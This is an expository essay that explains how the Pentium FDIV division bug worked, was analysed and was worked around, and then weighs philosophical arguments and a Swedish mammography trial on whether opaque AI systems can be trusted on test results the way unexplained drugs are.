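In long division by hand, we guess a digit of the quotient, subtract that many times the divisor, shift the remainder by one place and guess again. We have to correct a wrong guess before going on, which takes time. The Pentium used a method from the 1950s, called SRT after the initials of its three inventors, that tolerates guesses slightly too high or too low. It works in base 4, and each digit can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If *d* is the divisor, *p* the current remainder and *q* the chosen digit, each step replaces *p*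 with

4(*p* − *qd*).

When the chip divides 1.75 by 1.25, the first digit is 1, which leaves 0.5, or 2 after multiplying by four. The divisor goes into 2 only 1.6 times, but the chip may use 2 as the next digit. That leaves −0.5, or −2 after multiplying by four, and the next digit, −2, makes up for the excess subtracted in the previous step. Repeating these steps gives 1 + 2/4 − 2/16 + 2/64 − …, which approaches the correct answer, 1.4.

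Later digits can correct only some errors. Edelman (1997) explains in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* that the method works only while the remainder is between −8/3 and 8/3 times the divisor. When the remainder is just below the upper limit, the digit has to be 2. If the chip uses 0 instead, it subtracts nothing, the next remainder is more than ten times the divisor, and the quotient stays wrong.

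The Pentium chose digits quickly by looking them up in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading bits of the remainder and divisor. The designers left entries beyond the 8/3 limit at 0 because those entries should never be used. But five of the entries they left at 0 could be used, and should have held 2.

Wrong answers were rare, even with five bad entries out of 2,048, because of how the chip added. Carrying ones from digit to digit is slow, so the chip kept the remainder as two numbers, one for the sums and one for the carries it had yet to add in. It used only the leading bits of each for the lookup, so it could land one entry below the correct one for the true remainder. Edelman proves that a division can reach a bad entry only from the entry just below it, and only after long runs of ones have built up in both numbers.

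Only certain divisors can produce those runs, as Tim Coe, a chip designer at Vitesse Semiconductor, and Peter Tang of Argonne National Laboratory proved in 1995. Deley's *The Pentium division Flaw* gives their result. When the divisor is scaled by a power of two to lie between 1 and 2, its binary form must begin with 1.0001, 1.0100, 1.0111, 1.1010 or 1.1101, followed by at least six ones. About one random divisor in 200 qualifies, and most divisions by those still come out right because the dividend matters too. Numbers very slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 qualify. For example, 3 scales to 1.1000… in binary, and a number just below it scales to 1.0111111….

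### How Coe predicted a worse error

Coe started from only 23 numbers, which a German programmer, Andreas Kaiser, posted on 4 November. Kaiser had his Pentium calculate about 25 billion reciprocals of random numbers, and these were the ones for which it failed. In *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Coe recalls that he was thinking of buying a Pentium and began writing the numbers out in binary. All but two were a little less than three times a power of two, and the size of the shortfall followed a pattern that repeated whenever it shrank by a factor of four. Coe concluded that the chip divided in base 4. Because the failures were so rare, he suspected that it also kept its remainder in two parts, since he knew from earlier work that long runs of ones build up in both parts only after a very particular sequence of steps. He wrote a program that imitated such a divider, ran it on Kaiser's numbers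 and some nearby numbers that he assumed were safe, and noted what set the failures apart.

Kaiser had tested only reciprocals, so the dividend was always 1, and the divisor had to supply both the ones and the pattern that made them accumulate. This delayed the error until a late digit, where it barely affected the result. Coe saw that a different dividend could supply the starting pattern and make the error occur earlier. The smallest whole numbers he found that produced the error as early as possible were 4,195,835 for the dividend and 3,145,727 for the divisor. He had no Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop and typed the division into the calculator on one of its machines. The answer should be 1.33382045, but the Pentium gave 1.33373907, an error of 61 parts per million, about 16,000 times as large as the one Nicely had reported.

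Coe (1994) estimated in *Glaring FDIV bug in Pentium!* that about three random divisions in a trillion are wrong by more than one part in 100,000. At Kaiser's pace of 25 billion divisions a day, but with random dividends, a tester would have needed about two weeks to find such an error. So the model mainly saved time over plain testing, which would also have left the tester unsure whether there were worse errors. Edelman's analysis rules those out, because the first eight digits that the chip looks up are always right.

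Coe extended the model to sequences of digits that were not in Kaiser's list, predicted more failures, such as 48.999999 divided by 41.9999999, and went back to the shop to test them. They all failed. He also tried a couple of divisions in between, in case they failed too, and these came out right. His model of the fault was still slightly wrong. His program detected the error one step before it happened, and it reproduced the wrong answers by subtracting an amount he had fitted to them. He learned only later, from Intel, that the chip used a lookup table.

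### One in nine billion, or one in 400

In its first statement, reprinted in MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Affair*, Intel put the error rate at one in nine billion divisions and said that an average spreadsheet user might encounter an error once in 27,000 years. The rate is based on every pattern of bits being equally likely in both the dividend and the divisor. The waiting time is based on 1,000 divisions a day, though that works out to about 25,000 years. Coe wrote that he published his analysis partly because this rate was the only information Intel had disclosed about the bug, and users needed more to judge their own risk.

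On 12 December IBM stopped shipping computers with Pentiums, saying that a spreadsheet user could expect an error every 24 days. IBM Research (1994) had tested typical spreadsheet numbers by adding and subtracting random amounts such as $4.57, ten at a time. Depending on the number of digits, between 45 and 356 results in 100,000 had a bit pattern it classed as dangerous. If all patterns were equally likely, only one result in 13 billion would have one. Rounding makes these patterns more common. Neither 4.1 nor 1.1 has an exact binary form, so a computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 gets 2.9999999999999996, just below 3. IBM settled on a rate of one dangerous divisor in 1,000 and, for each of those, one harmful dividend in 100,000, which gives one error in 100 million divisions. It reached the figure of 24 days by assuming 15 minutes of solid calculation a day at nearly 5,000 divisions a second.

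The two waiting times differ by a factor of roughly 400,000. The error rates account for a factor of only about 90. Most of the gap comes from the number of divisions per day, which Intel put at 1,000 and IBM at 4.2 million. In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, an article in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, Gwennap disputes IBM's number. A spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions each time it recalculates, and a chip that got them right once will get them right again. A user would need millions of new numbers every day to reach IBM's figure. Gwennap also points out that IBM sold a competing processor.

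Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, found much higher error rates than IBM did. His *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (1995) describes a program that started from 1 and repeatedly added, subtracted, multiplied and divided its own results at random. The Pentium got 12 of about 50 million divisions wrong, and calculations that used those wrong results produced some 1,700 more wrong numbers. Pratt then took whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided one by another. About one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. For example, 4.999999 / 14.999999 should be 0.33333329, but the Pentium gave 0.333329.

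Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, calls such examples contrived and argues that anyone who starts with numbers already off by a millionth can't care much about accuracy. That objection is fair for 4.999999 but less fair for 4.1 − 1.1, where the user did nothing careless and the screen shows 3.0 (Stanford University News Service, *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*).

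| Numbers divided | Wrong divisions | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Random bit patterns | 1 in 9 billion | Intel |
| Results of sums with prices and other short decimals | 1 in 100 million | IBM Research |
| Results of random arithmetic starting from 1 | 1 in 4 million | Pratt |
| Any number, by one just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 | 1 in 200,000 | Coe |
| Whole numbers up to 100, each less a millionth | 1 in 400 (counting only errors above one part in a million) | Pratt |

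These figures are consistent because each describes a different population of divisions. This is the reference-class problem again, but here the explanation does much to solve it, because users learn from it which property of their own numbers to check. Someone who knew only the figure of one in nine billion would have had no reason to try 4.999999 / 14.999999. Coe and Tang's result also implies that a person who divides only by whole numbers up to 1,150 will never see an error, because the smallest whole number whose binary digits match one of the five patterns is 1,151, or 10001111111 in binary.

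Intel's estimate of how often ordinary users would encounter the bug seems to have been closer than IBM's. MathWorks, which makes the mathematical program MATLAB, released a version that reported every faulty division it corrected. A few dozen customers asked for it, and none reported a warning that they had not deliberately triggered. Wolfram Research's *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) says that the company's large set of routine tests for its program Mathematica never triggered the bug. As far as MathWorks knows, Nicely was the only person who encountered it without looking for it. But nobody outside Intel could have known this in November 1994, and customers were not willing to take Intel's word for it. On 20 December Intel offered everyone a new chip and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

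### Two ways to divide safely on a faulty chip

Cleve Moler of MathWorks wanted MATLAB to give correct answers on the chips people already had. His first idea was to have the program check each division *z* = *x*/*y* by computing *x* − *yz*. This remainder should be zero apart from rounding, but for Coe's pair it is 256. If the remainder was too large, the program would multiply *x* and *y* by 3/4, which leaves the true quotient the same, and divide again.

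This is an input-output method. It would work for any large error, whatever the cause, and Moler could have used it without knowing that the chip contained a table. But *A New Hardware/Software Pentium FDIV Workaround* (Moler, 1994) gives two reasons for dropping it. First, it is very hard to say how small a remainder has to be. The bug produces errors of every size down to the last digit, where they look like ordinary rounding, so any cutoff would miss some errors or raise false alarms. Second, the repair could fail. Three quarters of a number just below 3 is a number just below 9/4, which has the same binary digits as a number just below 9, and those numbers are at risk too. Moler probably would not have noticed this without Coe's analysis.

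In the method that he, Coe and the Norwegian programmer Terje Mathisen adopted, the program checks the divisor before dividing. If the divisor has one of the five patterns that can trigger the bug, the program first multiplies both numbers by 15/16. This moves the divisor away from all five patterns (a divisor just below 3, for example, becomes one just below 2.8125), and the chip carries enough extra digits internally for the rounded answer to exactly match a sound chip's. The test also flags many divisions that would have been correct, but scaling them is harmless.

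Mathisen timed both methods in processor cycles:

| | Safe divisor | Coe's pair |
|---|---|---|
| Division with no protection | 39 | 39 (wrong answer) |
| Checking the remainder | 78 | 192 |
| Testing the divisor | 48–49 | 60–62 |

Checking the remainder doubled the time for every division to guard against an error that almost never happens, while testing the divisor increased it by about 25%. Few programs spend much of their time dividing, so even the slower method might have been acceptable. The divisor test's greater advantage was that, as MathWorks puts it, the accuracy of every division is known beforehand, whereas with the remainder check a user finds out only after each division whether the answer looks right.

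That assurance depends on the explanation being correct. Coe had concluded from experiments with his model that a divisor is dangerous only if eight ones follow the opening pattern, and the first version of the test looked for eight. Intel's engineers and Tang then joined the work, and the group decided that they needed a proof from the design of the chip rather than a rule based on experiments. While they looked for one, Mathisen made the test scale every divisor that began with one of the five patterns, whatever came after it. This raised the time for an ordinary division to 58 cycles, but the test no longer depended on how many ones were needed. The proof showed that six ones, not eight, are required, and Coe later constructed a division that fails although the seventh digit after the pattern is 0. The original test would have missed this division, while the cruder remainder check would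 have caught it if the error was large enough.

The explanation also showed where else to look for errors. Peter McGavin, a reader of Moler's posting, asked whether other instructions might use the same faulty division circuit. Mathisen thought the other instructions probably relied on addition and multiplication. But Moler tried a scaled version of Coe's pair on the arctangent instruction and got a wrong result, which no test of division alone would have revealed.

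### Why the entries were missing

Intel's testing before release missed the bug, and Pratt suggests how even careful engineers can miss such a fault. A common standard requires a test suite to exercise every part of the design that can come into use. If the designers wrongly believe that certain table entries are unreachable, nobody tests those entries and the mistake goes unnoticed. Pratt thinks random tests are more likely to catch it. A Pentium that did nothing but divide random numbers would make an error about every 75 minutes, though someone would have to compare its answers with correct ones. Much rarer faults could escape such a test for years.

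Intel's official account, in *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994), is that the engineers calculated the table correctly, but a script that copied it into the chip's circuitry left out a few entries. *The Pentium Problem* mentions a rival story, in which somebody gave a faulty proof that the chip would never use those entries.

Thirty years later, Shirriff put a Pentium under a microscope and read the table off its transistors. He found 16 missing entries instead of five. The other 11 do no harm, because other choices in the table happen to make them unreachable. All 16 lie along the upper edge of the table, exactly where they would be if someone had drawn that edge an eighth of a unit too low. The designers had to lower several boundaries in the table by an eighth because the chip kept its remainder in two parts, but they did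 not have to lower this one. Pratt had suspected the same mistake in 1995. Shirriff concludes that the script copied the table faithfully and that the table itself was wrong. He infers this from the pattern of missing entries, which is so regular that a copying error is unlikely to have produced it.

If Shirriff is right, the published account of the bug's origin was false and the count of missing entries was too low when Moler and his colleagues wrote their software. The software still worked because it depended on which entries a division could reach and what happened when it reached them, which Coe and Tang had described correctly. A user needs only an explanation that separates the safe divisors from the dangerous ones.

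Intel had more reason to care how the entries went missing, since it was going to design other chips. Its repair of this one would have worked on either account. The engineers put a 2 in every unused entry at the top of the table, rather than only in the five missing ones, which removed the faulty edge and made the circuit about a third smaller. But the precautions against a similar bug depend on which account is right. A copying error can be caught by comparing the finished chip with the intended table. The Pentium already had a built-in circuit for this, which ran through all 2,048 entries and computed a checksum. According to Shirriff, the circuit was useless against this bug because the chip did contain the intended values. Catching a mistake in the mathematics requires checking the intended table itself against the 8/3 limit. Edelman mentions a program by Randal Bryant that performs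 such a check, although he was not sure that it would have worked directly on the Pentium.

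## Drugs without a known mechanism, and the same argument for AI

Moler and his colleagues could protect people with faulty Pentiums because they knew which divisors set off the fault. Doctors often lack this kind of knowledge about the drugs they prescribe. They have used lithium to steady mood for more than half a century, and nobody is sure why it works. They gave people aspirin for about seventy years before anyone found out how it relieves pain. If it is reasonable to take a drug nobody can explain, it may also be reasonable to rely on a neural network nobody can explain, provided someone has tested it well enough. Philosophers have debated this comparison since 2019, and its critics think drugs have something that networks lack.

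### What a trial can show

In a randomised trial, investigators randomly assign patients to get either a drug or an inactive placebo, then compare the two groups' outcomes. Because chance decides who gets the drug, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including characteristics nobody has thought of. If the drug group does better than chance can explain, the drug made the difference. This is a strong input-output method because it shows that the drug causes the benefit, though it doesn't show how.

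The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how badly doctors can go wrong without such a test. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and they therefore expected the drugs to save lives. The trial compared drug and placebo only in patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs, so by the measure doctors were using, the treatment worked in every patient who went on to receive it.

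NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, reports the final results for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. Doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the drugs died from it, compared with 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs in 1989, when the first figures came in, but two years later they still did not know why the drugs had caused the deaths.

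Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practice. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal signs of trouble were about equally common in both groups, and the difference in deaths was too small for a doctor to detect from experience. At these rates, if a doctor had 20 such patients, an average of 1.7 would die within ten months if all took the drug, and 0.7 if none did.

The doctors were right that the drugs suppress extra beats. They had inferred that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths because the two are correlated, but this was wrong for these drugs. Perhaps the extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, or perhaps the drugs did some other harm that outweighed the benefit. The death counts don't distinguish between these possibilities, but they were enough for doctors to stop giving the drugs to such patients.

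The theory was only partly to blame. Doctors had also used a convenient measurement, the number of extra beats, in place of the outcome that mattered, and a tester with no theory can make that mistake. Not knowing why the patients died was a problem too, because the trial included a third drug that suppresses extra beats, moricizine. An explanation of the deaths might have shown whether moricizine was dangerous. Without one, the investigators could find out only by continuing to give it to patients.

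### London's argument

Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, trace the comparison between drugs and AI to an influential 2019 argument by the philosopher Alex John London. London was answering people who think doctors should not follow a machine that cannot give reasons for its advice. He argued that much of medicine is already "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors often know that a treatment is associated with a benefit without having a theory that connects the two. An experienced doctor may also be unable to say how they reached a judgment, and another doctor might reach a different one from the same facts.

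London adds that confidence in theories has harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would keep the cancer from returning, and only trials showed that they were wrong. Researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it, but stopped the trial early because more of the people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying. By London's figures, about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use, and half of those that reach the last and largest trials fail there, though developers presumably had a reason to expect each of them to work.

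These figures show that a plausible mechanism is weak evidence that a drug works, though not that it is worthless. Developers have to pick a few molecules out of an enormous number, and if they picked at random, their success rate would probably be much lower than one in ten.

London wants regulators to treat a medical AI much as they treat a drug. They would approve it for a stated use after its makers had tested it on data from several places, looked for conditions in which it fails, and compared it with ordinary care in a trial that follows patients. Hospitals would keep checking it afterwards. Nobody would have to explain how it works, and London thinks a general rule in favour of explainable systems would lead to more deaths. The reasoning is the same as in the redundancy argument, but it concerns patients rather than costs. If an opaque system finds 80 cancers out of 100 and a transparent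 one finds 75, a hospital that chooses the transparent one leaves five more patients undiagnosed.

A popular counterexample comes from the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported on a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as safer than average. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care brought their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the people in greatest danger. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

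London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die given the care that hospitals normally provide. The mistake would be to use that prediction to decide who needs care, and the remedy is to test a system for the decision it will inform.

This seems right, but it doesn't explain how anyone would have noticed the problem. A test on past records would have confirmed the network's predictions, because patients with asthma did die less often. A randomised trial in which the network's predictions determined admissions would have exposed the danger, but only by harming patients who were sent home. Reading the model exposes the danger before anyone is harmed. So does an input-output method, in which a tester changes only the asthma entry in a patient's record and sees the predicted risk fall. Either way, the tester has to know that asthma makes pneumonia worse, which is medical knowledge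 and doesn't require understanding the network.

### An AI tested in the way drugs are

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the kind London asked for. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays). In the usual way, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system rated the risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones.

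The trial's main outcome was the number of women who had an *interval cancer*, a cancer found after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news report on the trial.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
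| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis had found that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but so few women had an interval cancer that chance could easily produce this difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Although ecancer presents the result as a reduction, Gommers and colleagues claim only that AI-supported reading is not appreciably worse. They had planned to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just inside that limit.

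The higher share of cancers found at screening should also be interpreted carefully. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have had about the same number of tumours. Most of the 65 additional cancers in the AI group therefore probably had counterparts in the other group that had not been detected within two years. Finding a tumour that early may save a woman's life, or it may lead to treatment for something that would never have made her ill. The heart drugs also did very well on an intermediate measure, which is a reason to distinguish between these two possibilities. Interval cancers are closer to what patients care about than the number of cancers found, but the trial does not yet show whether fewer women die.

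Nobody had to know how the network recognises a tumour to run this trial, or to conclude from it that the new procedure saves a great deal of work without much risk of missing more cancers. But the trial tested the network and the radiologists together, in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists with at least moderate experience. Kristina Lång, who led the research, wants continuous monitoring wherever screening programmes adopt such a system. A hospital with a different machine has to decide whether the Swedish result applies to it, and the table above doesn't help with that.

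### Computational reliabilism

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sets out *computational reliabilism*, a general theory of when people are justified in relying on an algorithm they cannot follow. It applies reliabilism to algorithms, so a person is justified in believing an output if the algorithm that produced it tends to give true outputs. This means that the algorithm would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, and a good record so far is only evidence of that.

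Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán lists signs of it, which he calls *reliability indicators*. Some are technical, such as accuracy on test data, sound handling of the data and the past success of similar designs. Others concern how well the algorithm fits established science, such as whether experts helped to build it and whether its categories make sense in their field. The rest are social, such as replication, clinical trials and open debate about the outputs. How much each indicator counts depends on the case, and none guarantees reliability. Users can assess many of them without tracing how the algorithm reached a particular output.

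On this view, accuracy is necessary but far from sufficient. Durán's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result did not come only from fitting chance patterns. Durán still denies that the output gives anyone a reason to believe that a person is a criminal, because who counts as one depends on laws, courts and social circumstances, and the network had no information about these.

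His verdict is surely correct, but he relies on knowledge about crime to reach it, and someone with only the test score could not have done so. Durán's theory thus reintroduces a good deal of explanation, though of the subject matter rather than the inside of the network.

Durán's main success story, BenevolentAI, has the same feature. The system searches biomedical data and research papers for links between diseases, genes and drugs. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Other researchers objected that baricitinib blocks a signalling pathway the body needs to fight viruses, so it could expose people with weak immune systems to infections such as shingles. Durán says the drug proved useful against Covid, but the objectors had used their knowledge of how it works to identify a group of patients it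 might harm.

### When a track record stops applying

A reliabilist needs to be able to say when past success is no longer a guide. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, approaches this through an objection by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Humphreys argues that a single error can be so serious that we should stop considering an algorithm reliable, even though the error hardly changes its success rate.

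One of Durán's examples is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance system used software that had worked well on the older Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 flew differently, and the number exceeded that limit. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket went off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

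This conversion never failed on the recorded Ariane 4 flights. An engineer who knew about the 16-bit limit and the new rocket's flight path could have worked out that this record no longer applied. A realistic simulation of the new flight would presumably also have shown it. As with the Patriot, the explanation showed exactly where safe use ended, but a well-chosen test could have found that limit without the explanation.

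One of Durán's rules for such cases is to run the algorithm again under similar conditions to find out whether an error was a freak event. If the same serious error returns, it is almost certainly systematic. This test is useful but limited. Repeating Coe's division on a Pentium would have given the same wrong answer every time, but it would not have shown the owner which other divisions were at risk.

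He proposes *conditional reliability* for cases where conditions change. An indicator that supports trust in one setting supports it in another only if the methods behind the indicator are reliable there too. He imagines a face-recognition program that measures distances between the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. When travellers start to wear surgical masks, border officials should suspend their trust in the program until the masks come off or someone has adapted the program to them. This is sensible, and doctors similarly withhold a drug from a patient during pregnancy.

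However, the rule is nearly circular as a test of whether a track record still applies. Under the rule, the record carries over if the method is reliable in the new conditions, which is what the user wanted to find out. The example works because we know what the program measures. Most people would suspect that masks matter to any face-recognition system, but they might not suspect a new camera or different lighting. If nobody knew which features a network used, users would have to test many such changes and hope they hadn't missed any.

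Durán also discusses Kathryn, a patient whom the program NarxCare flagged for possible misuse of prescription drugs because it counted her pets' prescriptions as her own. He says the people who assessed the program lacked an indicator for errors of this kind, and he relies on doctors and scientists to catch them by checking patients' histories and debating the results. Such checks might well have helped Kathryn if her doctor had doubted the score. Knowing why the program erred also helps other people, because it shows that the program may be wrong about anyone who collects medicine for an animal.

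Comparing outputs is sometimes enough to show that a system is unreliable. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was successful in the United States, although reporters found that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. The doctors there could see that it didn't suit their hospitals by comparing its recommendations with their own, without understanding why it failed. Users who can't make such a comparison would need some other warning.

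### Errors that more data do not reveal

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that nobody can assess the reliability of a model from test results alone. His argument starts from a distinction that physicists make between two kinds of error. Suppose someone weighs the same parcel *n* times on a scale that always reads a little high. Each reading is

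reading = true weight + *b* + *e*,

where *e* is a random disturbance that averages zero and *b* is the constant amount by which the scale is off. Averaging the readings shrinks the effect of *e* in proportion to 1/√*n*, but leaves *b* as it was. The random part is a *statistical* error, and the spread of the readings shows how large it is. The constant part is a *systematic* error. Nothing in the readings reveals it, and to estimate it we need a further assumption, for example that a certain reference weight really weighs one kilogram.

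The same holds for a network's error rate. If a network gets 5% of 1,000 test cases wrong, the true rate for cases of that kind is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%. With 100,000 test cases, the margin shrinks to 0.14 points. But if the patients in a new hospital differ from those in the test, the resulting error in the estimate is systematic, and adding more test cases of the same kind doesn't reduce it. Anyone who applies the test result to the new hospital is assuming that its patients are similar enough to those in the test.

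Scorzato emphasises that all science depends on assumptions that data cannot fully justify. Newton's laws passed every test for two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they fail. Scorzato nevertheless thinks that established sciences are better placed than neural networks, because they explain a wide range of phenomena with few assumptions. Experts can list these assumptions, question them and compare them with alternatives. They can usually also state in measurable terms where a theory applies. Nobody knows which details of a network matter to its outputs, so the full list of its assumptions may have to include billions of weights, which is too many for anyone to review.

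Scorzato calls a model interpretable to the extent that its complete set of assumptions is simple. He does not require anyone to follow a calculation step by step, since physicists could not do that for their own simulations. He claims that without interpretability, any estimate of reliability becomes less plausible. He makes an exception for uses in which somebody checks each result independently, such as a network that proposes new drugs for a laboratory to test.

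The same demand can be read as allowing lithium. Psychiatrists cannot say how lithium steadies mood, but Scorzato doesn't require them to. They rely on the short claim that a certain amount of lithium in the blood makes relapses less frequent in patients with a certain diagnosis, and they can measure the amount and check the diagnosis.

Then the Swedish mammography system may pass too. The claim that radiologists who use this software with this type of machine miss no more than a certain number of cancers is as short as the claim about lithium. Scorzato would probably answer that it leaves out the weights, but the claim about lithium also leaves out something every result depends on, the patient's brain chemistry. If we accept a summary of average results for lithium, we need a reason to reject one for the mammography system.

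Scorzato points to a possible reason, *adversarial examples*, which are images that a network misclassifies with more than 99% confidence although people cannot distinguish them from images it gets right. If differences that nobody can see may change the output, a short description of the conditions may omit something important. Patients also differ in ways that doctors cannot see, but long experience with lithium in very different people suggests that most of these differences matter little.

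That experience is a kind of testing, and Scorzato's argument allows for it. He discusses a widely used family of simulation methods that often have no proof that they settle on a definite answer. Scientists have worked out practical rules for when they do, partly by trial and error, and he considers such rules satisfactory if they are accurate. So testers could in principle meet his demand in the case of a neural network without explaining its internal workings, by finding a few simple conditions under which its performance stays the same. He reports that researchers have tried hard to find such rules for neural networks and have not succeeded. His argument is therefore stronger against anyone who applies a test result beyond the conditions of the test than against a hospital that stays within them.

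### Thermometers, litmus and neural networks

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks whether the usual reasons for trusting scientific instruments apply to neural networks. He argues that a good test record is not enough to justify trusting a network. Training can produce many different networks that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are also common as a group, though each is rare, and a test set will contain only some of them.

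Scientists have more than a record of past success as a reason to trust ordinary instruments. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle knocks electrons off the atoms of a gas, and these electrons release others until the avalanche makes a measurable electric charge. This has to happen as long as the voltage is high enough. People don't need to know the theory to use an instrument reliably. They used litmus to detect acids for centuries before modern chemistry, and Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody could yet explain properly how lenses bend light. Once they had found the conditions in which these instruments worked, they could rely on them because the underlying physical process was stable.

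A computer simulation has no such process connecting it to the weather or galaxy it represents. Scientists trust it because they know the equations, have reasons to accept them, and understand the methods used to solve them. They trust experts because experts can state their evidence and reasoning for others to check. A neural network, in Duede's view, offers none of these grounds. It is a mathematical function of its input, nobody knows what principles it embodies, and it can't give reasons for another expert to evaluate. Current methods for explaining networks mostly describe how an output would change if an input changed slightly. Duede still believes that scientists can be justified in trusting networks, but he concludes that the justification must be of a new kind, which experiments on networks may eventually supply.

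Duede does not discuss lithium, but his distinction suggests a good reply to London. Lithium resembles litmus in that, although nobody can fully explain its effect, the same substance acts on human bodies that work in much the same way everywhere. If that consistency is why we may rely on unexplained drugs, it doesn't automatically follow that we may rely on unexplained neural networks.

The reply is not conclusive. Flecainide and encainide also acted through stable physical processes, and they killed people. A network with fixed weights is also very stable in one sense, because it always gives the same output for the same image, apart from small rounding effects. The more important difference may be how well a test result applies to untested cases. Mercury expands smoothly as it gets warmer, so a thermometer that is right at 20 and at 30 degrees will be right at 25. A mammogram consists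 of millions of numbers, and adversarial examples mean we can't assume that a network that is right about one image will be right about another that looks the same. Drugs are somewhere in between. The effect of a dose usually lies between those of a smaller and a larger one, but a second medicine or a rare inherited condition can change it completely.

### What carries over from drug testing

Ratti and Zuchowski accept the comparison with drugs but think that people often draw the wrong conclusion from it. Long experience has shown that randomised trials work despite doctors' ignorance of mechanisms, not because of it. It doesn't follow that trials will work equally well for everything else that is poorly understood. Ratti and Zuchowski use the comparison to get ideas for testing AI, and look for the features that make drug testing trustworthy.

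Ratti and Zuchowski start from an account that London developed with the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman. A drug helps only at a suitable dose, on a suitable schedule, in certain patients and for a certain purpose. Developers spend years varying these conditions to learn where the drug works best and where it stops being useful. London and Kimmelman call the drug together with this information an *intervention ensemble*. The ensemble supports trust in two ways. It makes the drug work reliably under the conditions the developers have established, which Ratti and Zuchowski call *ensemble-reliability*. It also lets a doctor judge whether a new patient is similar enough to the people in the trials, which they call *use-reliability*.

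They propose an equivalent for AI, the *learning ensemble*. It would record what data, equipment and users the engineers built the system for, how they measured its performance and why they chose those measures, and what decisions the system should inform. For instance, a user who particularly wants to avoid false alarms needs to know how the engineers balanced them against missed cases. A statement of purpose would have ruled out using the pneumonia network to decide who needs intensive care.

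Ensemble-reliability seems to carry over well to AI. The Swedish trial established, much as a drug trial would, that a system works under stated conditions. Use-reliability is harder to transfer. A doctor deciding whether a trial applies to a patient compares things like age, kidney function and other medicines, because pharmacology and experience suggest that these matter. With an image-reading network, nobody may know which differences between two hospitals matter. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of a program that diagnoses Covid-19 from symptoms and gets worse as the virus mutates and the typical symptoms change. They argue that users can anticipate this only if they know which symptoms the program uses or can connect what it has learned to medical knowledge of the disease. They also recommend explanation methods for finding out whether a network responds to irrelevant parts of an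 image, a fault known as a shortcut.

London would probably reply that doctors face the same difficulty with drugs. Patients in a clinic are often older or sicker than those in the trials, and doctors have to guess whether the results apply. He could add that a network is much easier to retest. Testing a drug on a new group of patients takes years and puts them at risk, whereas a hospital with a thousand stored images and confirmed diagnoses could test a network in a day. And an explanation that identifies the wrong features may give false confidence, as the theory about extra heartbeats did.

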